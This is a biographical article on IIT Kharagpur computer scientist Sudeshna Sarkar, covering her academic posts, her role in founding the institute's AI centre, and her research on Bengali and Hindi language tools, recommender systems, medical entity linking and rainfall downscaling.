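# Sudeshna Sarkar: computer scientist at IIT Kharagpur

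## Education, posts and leadership of the AI centre

Sudeshna Sarkar is an Indian professor of computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur, in West Bengal. The IITs are public engineering universities with highly competitive admission. IIT Kharagpur, which began in 1951, is the oldest of them, according to the institute.

Her main field is natural language processing (NLP), which involves getting computers to analyse, search, translate or produce human language. She also works on machine learning, in which a programmer fits a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Much of her career has gone into low-resource languages, which have little of the digital text or hand-labelled data that language software learns from. Bengali, despite its more than 200 million speakers, was one when she began building tools for it. She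 had been on the Kharagpur faculty for about two decades when large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, appeared. These models are neural networks (programs whose many adjustable numbers are set using examples). They learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can follow written instructions.

### Degrees and posts

Sarkar received a BTech in computer science and engineering from IIT Kharagpur in 1989 and a master's degree from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1991. She then returned to Kharagpur for her doctorate. *Prof. Sudeshna Sarkar*, her entry in the expert directory of the Indian National Academy of Engineering (INAE), dates the PhD to 1996, as does an older first-person biography in CosmoLearning's *Artificial Intelligence with. Prof. Sudeshna Sarkar*. The instructor's note to NPTEL's *Introduction to Machine Learning*,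 an online course she teaches, gives 1995. She may have submitted her thesis in 1995 and received the degree in 1996, but this is a guess. The safer date is 1996, because INAE's experts supply their own entries.

According to NPTEL, she taught briefly at IIT Guwahati and IIT Kanpur before joining the Kharagpur faculty in 1998. If she held both posts after her doctorate, they fell within a period of two or three years.

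In her INAE entry, Sarkar lists NLP for Indian and low-resource languages first among her contributions, followed by text mining in news, law and biomedicine, and applications of AI in earth sciences, transport, education and retail. *Dr Sudeshna Sarkar*, her entry in the national researcher database Vidwan, lists 36 journal articles, 70 conference papers and one book. The same entry gives her only ten months of academic experience, so its publication totals may also be unreliable.

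Sarkar headed the Department of Computer Science and Engineering, which has 42 faculty members and around 100 PhD students by the current count in IIT Kharagpur's *Academics Units*, but the dates of her term are harder to establish. Jayanta Mukhopadhyay held the post from April 2010 to March 2013, according to the faculty biographies that accompany the department's newsletter, IIT Kharagpur's *Udbhabon@KGP* (2025). NPTEL introduced Sarkar as the current head for a course that started in July 2016, and did so again in 2017. She was still head in March 2018, when the institute announced its AI centre. Her biography for NPTEL's 2021 run no longer included the title.

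So she was in office by mid-2016 and stayed until at least March 2018. Mukhopadhyay served exactly three years. If Sarkar served a single term of the same length, it began no earlier than March 2015 and ended by the summer of 2019. DQIndia's *IIT Kharagpur Invites Applications for Free Online Course on Machine Learning* describes her as head in 2023, but its wording repeats the old course biography almost exactly, so it is poor evidence of a second term.

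### Online courses and honours

Sarkar has probably reached her largest audience through NPTEL, the National Programme on Technology Enhanced Learning, through which the IITs and the Indian Institute of Science offer courses online. An earlier set of her lectures, "Artificial Intelligence", is also online. Enrolment figures are available only for her course "Introduction to Machine Learning". NPTEL counted 3,753 students for the 2016 run and 14,833 for the 2017 run, both while enrolment was still open. The figure for July to September 2021 was 24,468.

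Enrolment is free, so it is a weak measure of how many people learned the material. In 2021, 2,083 people registered for the exam and 1,383 qualified for a certificate. Those who qualified were about two thirds of those who registered and under 6 per cent of those who enrolled. A certificate required an overall score of at least 40 per cent. The exam counted for three quarters of the score, and the best six of eight assignments counted for the rest. Ten people scored 90 per cent or above, which was the top band.

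The course lasts eight weeks. It starts with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers to predict the answers for new cases. Students work through linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods, naive Bayes, support vector machines and neural networks, and finish with clustering, where the examples have no answers. They also learn to watch for overfitting. A program flexible enough to reproduce its training examples perfectly may have learned their random quirks, in which case it predicts poorly on new ones. The usual check is cross-validation, which is on the syllabus from the first week. It involves splitting the examples into, say, ten parts, fitting the program on nine, counting its errors on the tenth, and repeating until every part has been used for testing.

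The seventh week turns to theory, and in particular to how many examples a learner needs. In the simplest textbook case, the learner has a finite set *H* of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks any rule that fits all its training examples. If those examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases, then

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to keep the error rate at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving the error one will tolerate doubles the number of examples. A richer set of rules raises it too, though only with the logarithm of the set's size. A researcher with a few thousand labelled sentences of Bengali faces the same constraint from the other side: the data are fixed, and something else has to give.

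The topics DQIndia listed for the 2023 run match those of the eight-week course in 2016. One week covers neural networks, ending with an introduction to deep neural networks. The first book on NPTEL's reading list is Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning*, from 1997. By 2023 the field's focus had moved to large language models, so the course teaches the basics but not current practice.

Sarkar was A K Singh Chair Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Kharagpur from 2021 to 2023, and INAE elected her a Fellow in 2023. A named chair is an honour that a professor holds in addition to her ordinary post, usually funded by a donor. By December 2025 the institute had appointed her to another named chair. Its name appears as "AVLN Rao and Tulasi Ramalakshmi Aluru" in the department's newsletter and as "AVLN Rai and Thulasi Raama Rao" in her faculty biography.

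### How the AI centre began

At the institute's annual Foundation Day on 18 August 2017, Partha Pratim Chakrabarti, then its director and an AI researcher in Sarkar's department, announced plans for a Centre of Excellence in AI research. Firstpost (2017) reported that he estimated the core infrastructure would cost Rs 20 crore (200 million rupees). He expected large projects on climate and healthcare to need more money, and alumni were to help raise the funds.

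The first funding came in March 2018, when Capillary Technologies, which sells customer-engagement and e-commerce software to retailers, provided Rs 5.64 crore, a little over a quarter of Chakrabarti's figure. India Education Diary's *IIT Kharagpur to boost Artificial Intelligence education supported by Capillary Technologies* lists computing equipment, hardware simulation platforms, software and course design as uses for the money, but not salaries. The institute was relying on people it already had, and Pallab Dasgupta, its dean for sponsored research, named AI specialists in fields from digital healthcare to climate studies who would work with the centre.

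Capillary already had ties to the institute. NDTV reported that the company had developed in the institute's business incubator, and its chief executive, Aneesh Reddy, said it had been putting more than Rs 40 lakh (4 million rupees) a year into research projects. Krishna Kumar Mehra, one of the company's founders, earned his BTech in Sarkar's department in 2006. Subrat Panda and Pravanjan Choudhury, who were to lead the work on Capillary's side, both had doctorates from the department.

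The announcement put Sarkar, as head of Computer Science and Engineering, in charge of the project for the institute, together with the two electrical engineering departments. It does not show how much of the design was hers. The director, the dean and the company's chief executive made the public statements. In *IIT-KGP to set up AI research centre in JV with Capillary Technologies*, by the Business Standard reporter Umarji, Chakrabarti described the centre's structure as four "quadrants": education and training, research, projects, and incubation and entrepreneurship.

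Chakrabarti's most concrete promise in March 2018 was a one-year certificate, taught in four quarters, for working professionals and recent graduates. Classes would start in Kharagpur and Bangalore and spread to other cities, with industry experts teaching alongside the institute's own faculty. He planned to cap each location at 70 students to protect quality. The institute's later descriptions of the centre don't mention the certificate.

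The centre opened in April 2018. An early version of its website, IIT Kharagpur's *Centre for Artificial Intelligence*, lists Sarkar as the centre's head and research, industry projects, teaching and support for start-ups as its four tasks. Later that year, the institute and its alumni held two AI summits in Bengaluru and Kharagpur, where about 1,100 engineering students met researchers, entrepreneurs and people from industry, according to OpenGov Asia.

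### The 2020 AI hub

Two years later, in November 2020, the institute announced a separate body, a technology innovation hub for AI and machine learning. The central government's Department of Science and Technology gave it a grant of Rs 170 crore, about thirty times Capillary's seed money. The grant was part of a national mission on cyber-physical systems, such as farm machines or traffic networks, in which software senses and controls something physical. The institute set up a special-purpose company, the AI4ICPS I Hub Foundation, to turn laboratory prototypes into products that industry could make at scale. Its staff said there were 32 technologies to develop and more than 50 interested companies.

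Sarkar had a more modest role in the hub. The principal investigator was Debdoot Sheet, an assistant professor in electrical engineering and at the AI centre. A news-agency report in The Week named Sarkar as one of four colleagues driving the effort to set up the hub with him, alongside more than 80 other faculty members. According to KGP Chronicle, Niloy Ganguly, another professor from her department, was the hub's project director by March 2024.

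The hub also took on some of the teaching the centre had planned. From September to December 2023 it ran an online certification course, "Hands-on AI for real-world applications", with the training company TCS iON.

### From centre to department, and who headed it

The centre became a full department in 2024. KGP Chronicle's *Month* (2024), the campus news site's page for March 2024, reports that the centre was launching an MTech in AI. Students would be admitted through GATE, the national entrance test for postgraduate engineering, and would take ten theory courses in their first two semesters, four of them compulsory. A BTech in AI was also introduced, and IIT Kharagpur says the centre became a department with the introduction of the new degrees. Virendra Tewari, by then the institute's director, inaugurated the Department of Artificial Intelligence on 29 August 2024.

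Sarkar was almost certainly the centre's first head. Her current faculty biography describes her as its "Former (Founding) Head", which agrees with the early website. She may also have headed Computer Science and Engineering at the same time, though the evidence is slight. The office telephone number beside her name on that website is the one the department now gives for its head.

The record of who led AI at IIT Kharagpur after Sarkar is unclear. *Faculty*, the AI department's staff list, names Prabir Kumar Biswas as head and lists Niloy Ganguly under former faculty as "Founding Head". It does not include Sarkar. Most likely, Sarkar started the centre in 2018 and Ganguly was the first head of the department that replaced it in 2024, so their titles do not conflict. This fits Ganguly's other posts, as he was a visiting professor in Hannover in 2021 and 2022 and head of Computer Science and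 Engineering by December 2025. These dates suggest that he led the AI department between August 2024 and the end of 2025 and that Biswas succeeded him, though no source states when either held the post.

It is less clear when Plaban Kumar Bhowmick was head. IIT Kharagpur's *Academics Units* lists him as head in an undated entry that still uses the name Centre for Artificial Intelligence and a matching email address. The staff list with Biswas at the top lists him as an associate professor. He may have led the centre in its last years, between Sarkar and Ganguly, or become head of the department more recently without anyone updating the rest of the entry. The old name and address make the earlier date more likely but don't settle it.

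The date Sarkar stepped down as head of the AI centre is unknown. Her INAE entry, which she wrote no earlier than 2023, lists her as a professor in both Computer Science and the AI centre but doesn't mention a headship. People seldom omit such a title while they hold it, so she may already have stepped down when she wrote the entry. August 2024, when the centre became a department, is a reasonable latest date.

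Her department's brochure for its 2026 research scholars' day lists both of her headships as past and describes her as a professor of computer science and engineering, a chair professor and a Fellow of INAE. Two undated profiles still describe her as head of the centre, but neither outweighs the brochure. They are the National Digital Library of India's speaker biography, *Prof. S. Sarkar*, and Ashoka University's *Sudeshna Sarkar*. Her own website, *Home Page of Sudeshna Sarkar*, lists only the professorship.

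Outside Kharagpur, Sarkar is an adviser to the Ashoka School of Advanced Computing, part of a private university in Haryana, near Delhi. The Ashoka profile lists this post, though it is out of date about Kharagpur.

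## Language tools for Bengali and Hindi

Most of Sarkar's language research before the chatbot era dealt with a shortage of labelled text, in which a person has marked features such as every noun or name by hand. She and her colleagues had about 45,000 words of labelled text for one of their first Bengali tools, while researchers working on English had a million or more.

Word endings make the shortage worse. English puts "in" or "of" before a noun, whereas Bengali usually adds an ending to the noun, so "in Patna" is *Patnay* and "of the earthquake" is *bhumikamper*. One noun therefore has many forms, and a program that treats each form as a separate word needs examples of them all. Hindi makes more use of postpositions, which are separate words placed after the noun, but its nouns and verbs also change form.

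### Labelling words in Bengali

Part-of-speech tagging means marking each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. This is difficult because many words can be more than one part of speech. Dandapat, Sarkar and Basu (2007), in *Automatic Part-of-Speech Tagging for Bengali*, counted an average of 1.77 possible tags per word in their training text. Anupam Basu, a colleague in Sarkar's department, worked with her on several of these projects.

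Their simplest tagger was a hidden Markov model. It treats the tags as a hidden sequence behind the visible words, and picks the tags *t* that make this product as large as possible for the words *w*:

∏ P(*wᵢ* | *tᵢ*) × P(*tᵢ* | *tᵢ₋₁*)

The first factor is how often a given tag goes with that particular word, and the second is how often one tag follows another. Both come from counts in the labelled text. Counting fails for words that never occur in that text, which made up 14 per cent of the words in the test sentences.

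The team tried two remedies. One was to use the last few letters of a word as a clue to its tag. The other was a morphological analyser, a program that splits a word into root and ending and lists the tags it could have, so that the tagger chooses among a few tags instead of all 40. This is the percentage of words each version tagged correctly, by the amount of labelled text:

| Tagger | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 40,000 words |
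|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model alone | 57.5 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| With word endings | 75.1 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| With the analyser | 82.4 | 84.1 | 86.6 |
| With both | 84.7 | 87.4 | 88.8 |

A tagger trained on 10,000 labelled words with both aids did better than one trained on 40,000 without them. Unlabelled text helped much less. Adding 100,000 words of it raised the plain model's accuracy from 57.5 to 63.4 per cent with the smallest labelled training set and made no difference with the largest.

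The specially built tagger scored only a little more than a percentage point above TnT, an existing general-purpose tagger that reached 87.4 per cent on the same 40,000 words. Dandapat and colleagues made sure that the analyser's dictionary contained every word in the test, which nobody can do for new text. Taggers for English already scored above 95 per cent.

Names caused the most trouble. The version with the analyser but without word endings mistook 44 per cent of proper nouns for common nouns.

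### Finding names in Hindi

Named entity recognition, finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text, is harder in Hindi than in English because Hindi script has no capital letters. Many ordinary Hindi words are also people's names. In *Word Clustering and Word Selection based Feature Reduction*, Saha, Mitra and Sarkar (2008) worked with 243,000 words from the newspaper *Dainik Jagaran*, in which annotators had marked 16,491 names and dates.

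They used a maximum entropy model, which computes the probability of each tag from clues in the surrounding text:

p(tag | context) = exp(Σ *wᵢ* *fᵢ*(context, tag)) / Z(context)

Each feature *fᵢ* is 1 if a statement such as "the neighbouring word is *nagara* (township) and the tag is *place*" is true, and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weight *wᵢ* of each feature. The normaliser Z adds up the exponentials for all the tags, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Among all the models that reproduce how often each feature occurs in the training text, this form has the highest entropy, which means it assumes as little as possible beyond those counts. It can also use overlapping clues, such as a word and its own ending, that are awkward to fit into a hidden Markov model.

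The model had too many weights. The corpus contained 17,456 different words, and each needed its own weights as a neighbour of a possible name. Most words are rare, so there were only a handful of examples from which to set their weights. Saha and his co-authors therefore sorted the words into 100 groups and assigned weights to the groups instead.

A simplified example with two tags, *place* and *not a name*, and invented weights shows why this helps. Suppose *nagara* appeared beside place names dozens of times in training, and the model gave that clue a weight of 1.5 for *place*. *Gaanva* (village) hardly occurred, so its weight stayed at 0. An unfamiliar word beside *gaanva* then has a probability of e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.5 of being a place. If *nagara* and *gaanva* share a group, the weight of 1.5 applies to both, and the probability rises to e¹·⁵ / (e¹·⁵ + e⁰), or about 0.82.

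The real system grouped words in much the same way. For each word, the team measured how often its neighbour was a person, a place, an organisation, a date or none of these. The neighbour was a place 51 per cent of the time for *nagara* and 55 per cent for *gaanva*, so the two words count as similar.

They scored the system by F-value, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of names it found. Their best system without grouping scored 75.6. Widening the context from one word away to two and adding word beginnings as a clue lowered the score to 72.7, a sign of overfitting. With groups in place of words, the same wider context raised the score to 79.0. Keeping individual weights for the most informative words and using groups for the rest gave 80.0.

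That supports their explanation that the plain model had too many weights for its data. But the final score may be slightly too high, because they tried several numbers of groups and kept the best, and they describe no separate text for making that choice.

### Correcting text-message spelling

Texting creates a similar shortage because people shorten the same word in different ways, such as "tmrw", "2moro" or "tomoro" for "tomorrow". In 2007 Monojit Choudhury, working with Sarkar, Basu and others, built a hidden Markov model to recover the standard word. The visible sequence is the characters the sender typed, and the hidden sequence is the letters and sounds of the standard word. The model includes sounds because some characters stand for them, like the "2" in "2day".

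In the message "very gd", "gd" could stand for "good" or "god". Suppose people keep a consonant with probability 0.9 and drop a vowel with probability 0.6 (these numbers are also invented). Shortening "good" to "gd" means keeping the g, dropping two vowels and keeping the d, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.29. Shortening "god" means dropping only one vowel, which has a probability of about 0.49, so "god" is the better match on spelling alone.

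Taking the previous word into account reverses that. If "good" follows "very" 2 per cent of the time and "god" follows it 0.01 per cent of the time, multiplying by these figures puts "good" ahead by a factor of 120. A bigram language model is a table of how often one word follows another.

Choudhury's team set the model's probabilities using text messages matched word by word with standard English. The model corrected 57.7 per cent of the texting words, nearly three times as many as the spelling checker Aspell did. Adding a bigram model cut the error rate by 35 per cent. The messages were in English, so the work is more relevant to informal writing in general than to Indian languages.

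### Parsing Bengali with a Hindi parser

A dependency parser works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. In "the white cat ate", "the" and "white" depend on "cat", and "cat" depends on "ate". People usually train a parser on a treebank, a collection of sentences whose structure linguists have marked by hand. Hindi had a free treebank of more than 16,000 sentences. The only Bengali treebank, prepared for a 2009 contest, had about 1,300 sentences, and researchers couldn't download it freely.

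Ayan Das, who worked with Sarkar on this problem for several years, tried training the parser on Hindi and running it on Bengali. The vocabularies differ, so the trick is to delete the words and keep only their grammatical tags. Das, Saha and Sarkar (2016), in *Cross-lingual transfer parsing from Hindi to Bengali using delexicalization and chunking*, give as an example a sentence about 99 people dying in an earthquake in Patna. (The Saha here is Agnivo Saha, not Sujan Kumar Saha, who led the work on Hindi names.) In simplified tags, it looks like this:

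| Meaning | Hindi | Hindi tags | Bengali | Bengali tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in Patna | *Patna mein* | name, postposition | *Patnay* | name |
| because of an earthquake | *bhukamp ke dwara* | noun, postposition, postposition | *bhumikamper phale* | noun, postposition |
| 99 people | *99 admi* | number, noun | *99 jon lok* | number, classifier, noun |
| died | *mare* | verb | *mara jay* | verb, verb |

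Even without the words, the two strings of tags don't match, but the phrases do, and they come in the same order. The team therefore split each sentence into phrases, or chunks, and kept only the main word of each, which reduced both sentences to *name, noun, noun, verb*. They trained the parser on the reduced Hindi sentences, ran it on the reduced Bengali ones, and then attached each omitted word to the main word of its chunk.

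On 150 Bengali test sentences, the parser trained on full Hindi sentences attached 65.1 per cent of the words correctly. Chunking raised that to 78.2 per cent.

In *Development of a Bengali parser by cross-lingual transfer from Hindi* (2016), the same three researchers parsed Hindi sentences that had Bengali translations, copied the structure to the matching Bengali words and trained a new parser on the result. Working with chunks let them copy 36,196 usable trees instead of 21,554. Accuracy rose from 67.4 to 80.6 per cent, or from 47.2 to 62.1 per cent when the parser also had to name the relation, such as subject or object.

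Across the 14 relations in their error counts, chunking produced 147 more correct links. Of these, 125 were inside phrases, and 88 of those simply attached punctuation marks. Only 22 were between phrases, where links show who did what to whom. Subjects and objects improved a little, while possessives got worse, probably because the skeleton omits some of the endings that mark them. So chunking helped, but the 13-point rise overstates how much it improved the parser's analysis of sentence meaning.

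A small amount of Bengali data helped more than a large amount of Hindi data. The best parser in the 2009 contest, which provided about 1,000 Bengali sentences for training, scored 90.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the contest marked only links between phrases, though those are the harder links.

Das and Sarkar then worked on languages less alike than Hindi and Bengali, whose phrase order also differs. With Affan Zaffar, they had already combined treebanks from several languages in *Delexicalized transfer parsing for low-resource languages using transformed and combined treebanks* (2017). In *A Little Perturbation Makes a Difference*, Das and Sarkar (2019) instead changed the word order of the training sentences. They moved some words in English trees to the other side of the word they depend on, so that "Now you write your own story" became "Now you your story own write". This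 weakened the parser's reliance on English word order. Average accuracy over 29 languages rose from 62.1 to 66.3 per cent, and accuracy on Hindi rose from 26.6 to 45.0 per cent.

They also tested a version that reordered the English trees using statistics from just 20 hand-marked trees in the target language. This version reached 69.9 per cent for Hindi. If a linguist is available for a few days, marking a small set of trees by hand is probably worth doing first.

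In *Improving cross-lingual model transfer by chunking*, Das and Sarkar (2020) returned to phrases and tested the method on nine languages, including English but not Bengali. With a parser trained on English, chunking raised the average score from 48.0 to 56.8 per cent. Excluding English, where chunking greatly lowered the score, the average rose from 42.2 to 54.7 per cent. The score for Hindi nearly doubled, from 26.5 to 51.1, but French and German, whose word order is closer to English, each lost two or three points.

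With a parser trained on Hindi, the average rose from 41.5 to 45.6, but accuracy on links between phrases fell from 39.0 to 38.2. As in the Bengali experiments, the improvement was mostly within phrases. The method is at least easy to apply, since a program for finding chunks stopped improving after about 500 labelled sentences.

### Searching English documents in Hindi

A person who reads English but prefers to type in Hindi needs a search engine that finds English documents from Hindi queries. The engine can look up each Hindi word in a dictionary, but dictionaries don't cover every word. In *Using Word Embeddings for Query Translation*, Bhattacharya, Goyal and Sarkar (2016) used word vectors to translate the missing words.

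A word vector is a list of numbers, 200 in this case, that a program computes from the company a word keeps. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The team computed one set from Hindi newspapers and another from English ones, with no need for the articles to be translations of each other. They then took pairs from a dictionary, with Hindi vectors *xᵢ* and English vectors *yᵢ*, and looked for the matrix *W* that minimises

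Σ ‖*W xᵢ* − *yᵢ*‖²

Multiplying a Hindi vector by *W* gives a point among the English vectors, and the nearest English words serve as translations. For *khela* (game), the similarity was 0.80 with "game", 0.69 with "football" and 0.25 with "computer". The method also handled English words in Hindi spelling that the dictionary lacked, returning "cancer", "disease" and "leukemia" for *kaiMsara*.

The program handled names separately, because the vector for one political party lies close to the vectors for its rivals. It converted the Hindi letters of each name to Roman ones and looked for the closest spelling in a list of English names.

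The test used 50 queries and nearly 400,000 English news articles. The measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant articles rank nearer the top.

| How the query reached English | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | 0.169 |
| Word vectors | 0.284 |
| Word vectors and dictionary | 0.298 |
| Query written in English by a person | 0.322 |
| Google Translate | 0.357 |
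| All three automatic methods together | 0.372 |

Word vectors easily beat the dictionary and needed only ordinary text and a word list. Bhattacharya and colleagues also report results 15 per cent better than the English queries, but most of that gain came from Google Translate, which was 11 per cent better than the English queries on its own. Google Translate was already the better tool for Hindi in 2016, so the vectors made more sense for languages that no such translation system covered.

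### What large language models have changed

Large language models have made most of these separate tools unnecessary in everyday software. With one network trained on text in many languages, a user can ask questions in Hindi about an English document, and no one has to build a tagger, chunker or parser first. The research above is mainly of historical interest, though the shortage that prompted it remains.

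*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two of Nvidia's open models, still describes natural text as scarce in many Indian languages. To get more, Nvidia had another model translate English documents. This produced about 2.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for twelve languages, including 225 billion in Roman letters, which many Indians use when they type. Das and Sarkar also drew on a language with more data, but they borrowed sentence structure rather than whole documents. The risk of Nvidia's approach is that a model learns translated prose about subjects that English speakers chose to write about.

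Word endings still need attention. Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces, and one designed around English tends to break Indian words into many small fragments. BharatGen, a government-backed Indian project, fitted its tokenizer to the structure of Indian words. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's model, which has 2.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and is small by current standards. Indian languages made up a quarter of its training text.

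How well the models now handle Bengali and Hindi depends on what one tests. *Structural Silence* (2026) concludes that general-purpose models do substantially worse on Bengali tasks than on the same tasks in English, but it relies on evaluations from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

Newer results suggest that reasoning is no longer the main obstacle, and that a model can solve competition problems set in an Indian language yet still handle the language itself poorly. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) tested open models on an Indian-language version of AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for schools. With four attempts per problem, the models scored between 71 and 95 per cent. On a test of language and script, the same models scored between 22 and 80, and the one that did best at mathematics scored 48.

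In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology compared five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Sarvam-M, an Indian model with 24 billion, beat larger ones on knowledge of Indian culture. All five refused every harmful request in a multilingual safety test, but their scores on safety in digital public services ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. All five are fairly small, and the strongest commercial models may well do better.

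Researchers are now writing Bengali tests for problems that taggers and parsers never had to handle. *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (2026) covers phrases whose meaning can't be worked out from their words, *BenHalluEval* (2026) covers invented facts, and *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026) examines whether models treat speakers of regional dialects as well as those who write the standard language.

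## Machine learning for shopping, medicine, weather and schools

Sarkar has also applied machine learning to recommendations, medical text, rainfall and school exams, usually with someone else as first author. Maunendra Sankar Desarkar led the main work on recommendations, and Pabitra Mitra, a co-author on the Hindi name finder, worked on much of the weather and transport research. Newer methods have improved on most of the results from before 2025.

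### Recommendations from preferences

A recommender system guesses what a customer will like from the ratings that this customer and others have already given. Star ratings are awkward for this because people use the scale differently. Desarkar (2015), in *PREFER*, a talk on this research, gives an example in which two people rate the same three films:

| Film | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
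| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

The first person gave C a 4, their lowest rating, and the second gave A a 4, their highest. A program that compares the stars directly would treat the first person as liking C as much as the second likes A. Comparing films in pairs avoids this. The first person prefers A and B to C, and the second prefers A to B and C. Both prefer A to C, and they don't prefer opposite films in any pair, even though they never gave a film the same number of stars.

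Subtracting each person's average rating would also correct for generosity, but it wouldn't remove differences in how widely people spread their ratings. A comparison is unaffected by those differences, but it doesn't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

Desarkar, Saxena and Sarkar (2012), in *Preference relation based matrix factorization for recommender systems*, built such comparisons into matrix factorisation, a standard method that gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. Their program predicts how far user *u* prefers item *i* to item *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

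1 / (1 + exp(−*pᵤ* · (*qᵢ* − *qⱼ*)))

Here *pᵤ* is the user's list, *qᵢ* and *qⱼ* are the items' lists, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if a user's list is (1, 2), film A's is (1.0, 0.8) and film C's is (0.6, 0.3), subtracting C's list from A's gives (0.4, 0.5). The sum is then 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4, which gives a predicted preference for A of 0.80, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Training adjusts the lists until the predictions fit the known comparisons.

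To recommend items, the program adds up *pᵤ* · (*qᵢ* − *qⱼ*) for each candidate over all the other items and picks those with the highest totals. The other items' contribution to the total is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on *pᵤ* · *qᵢ*, as in ordinary factorisation. The method differs from it only in how the program learns the numbers.

It put more suitable items in the top five and top ten than ordinary factorisation did, especially for users who had rated many items. *Rating prediction using preference relations based matrix factorization* (2012), a companion paper by Desarkar and Sarkar, converts the scores back into stars by fitting a straight line for each user. On a sample of 485,333 Netflix ratings, its predictions were off by 0.72 stars on average, against 0.85 for ordinary factorisation. An earlier method by Desarkar, Sarkar and Mitra, which treats users'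 comparisons as weighted votes, had an error of 0.76, so about two thirds of the improvement predates the 2012 work. On a smaller sample, the errors were 0.72 for the 2012 method, 0.81 for ordinary factorisation and 0.77 for the earlier method.

The team took all these comparisons from existing star ratings and did not ask anyone to choose between two films. Desarkar left open what problems a real system that asked people to choose might have. One is the number of questions, since 100 films make 4,950 pairs.

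Other researchers also developed methods that learn from pairs. *Preference Relation-based Markov Random Fields for Recommender Systems* groups the 2012 paper with two similar approaches from 2009. Choudhary and Desarkar later extended the method in *PReFacTO*, but commercial recommenders now learn mostly from what people click, watch and buy. Statisticians have applied the formula to paired comparisons since the 1950s, and chatbot developers now use it to learn from people's choices between two answers.

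### Matching disease names

Medical writers use many names for one disease, such as "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma". To gather everything written about it, a program must link each mention to a standard entry in a medical vocabulary. This step, called entity linking, follows named entity recognition, which only finds the mentions.

*Medical Entity Linking using Triplet Network*, a June 2019 workshop paper by Mondal, Purkayastha and colleagues, describes a system that Sarkar helped to build with the drug-research company Excelra. The team used 792 abstracts of medical papers in which annotators had linked 6,892 disease mentions to their database entries. They tested the system on 100 of these abstracts, which contained 960 mentions.

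The program first draws up a shortlist. It represents each name as the sum of its word vectors and keeps up to three entries whose vectors are close to the mention's. It then adds up to seven entries that share words with the mention, if the shared words make up at least a tenth of the distinct words in the two names. For the mention "bacteremic infections due to Neisseria", the correct name "bacterial neisseria infections" shares two words out of six. "Screw-Worm Infections" shares one out of six, so it also makes the shortlist.

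A small neural network then ranks the shortlist. In training it sees triplets, each made up of a mention, the right name and a wrong name, and turns each of the three into a list of 128 numbers. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

max(0, distance to right name − distance to wrong name + margin)

Suppose the margin is 0.5, and the mention above lies 0.9 from the right name and 1.1 from "Screw-Worm Infections". The loss is 0.9 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 0.3. The right name is already closer, but by less than the margin, so training keeps moving the points. Once the distances are 0.5 and 1.4, the sum is −0.4, so the loss is 0 and that triplet no longer changes the network.

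With fixed word vectors, the triplet network chose the right entry for 86.09 per cent of mentions, just below the best earlier system's 86.10. Letting training adjust the vectors raised the figure to 87.85, and building vectors from parts of words, which helps with rare medical terms, raised it to 89.65. Some abbreviations are ambiguous, such as "AS", which can stand for Angelman syndrome or ankylosing spondylitis. Replacing abbreviations with the full terms found elsewhere in the abstract brought the final figure to 90.01 per cent, about 38 more correct mentions than the best earlier system.

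Mondal and colleagues also describe errors that better vectors would not fix. The system linked "colorectal adenoma" to an entry mainly about "colorectal" because it had no way to determine which word mattered more. The annotators had also linked "dysmorphic features" to different entries in different sentences, which a program that compares only names can't reproduce.

The test covered only diseases. Within a year, *Improving Broad-Coverage Medical Entity Linking with Semantic Type Prediction and Large-Scale Datasets* (2020) used much larger collections and predicted what type of thing a mention refers to. Language models that read the whole sentence have since replaced small networks of this kind.

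### Local rainfall from climate models

Climate models divide the world into cells that are often 100 kilometres or more across, but someone planning a dam or flood defences needs rainfall for one river basin. Statistical downscaling estimates this by learning from past records how local rain relates to large-scale conditions such as pressure and humidity.

Misra, Sarkar and Mitra (2018), in *Statistical downscaling of precipitation using long short-term memory recurrent neural networks*, used a network that reads the weather as a sequence and carries a memory from one step to the next. In its standard form, the memory *c* at step *t* is

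*cₜ* = *fₜ* *cₜ₋₁* + *iₜ* *gₜ*

The network computes *f*, the share of the old memory to keep, and *i*, the share of the new information *g* to add. After seven daily steps, 48 per cent of a signal is left if *f* stays at 0.9, and almost none if it stays at 0.3. The network can therefore learn how long a wet spell matters, whereas an ordinary regression on one day's conditions uses no information from earlier days. The team combined the network with an autoencoder, a network that compresses many inputs into fewer numbers.

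The team tested the model on the Mahanadi basin in India and the Campbell River basin in Canada. Researchers who had already developed methods for these basins shared their code and data, which made the comparison fairer than rebuilding their methods from descriptions. In both basins, the new model had the lowest squared error and was best at matching the timing of rain and capturing extremes. Extremes need a separate measure because a model can keep its average error low by predicting moderate rain every day and missing the heaviest rain.

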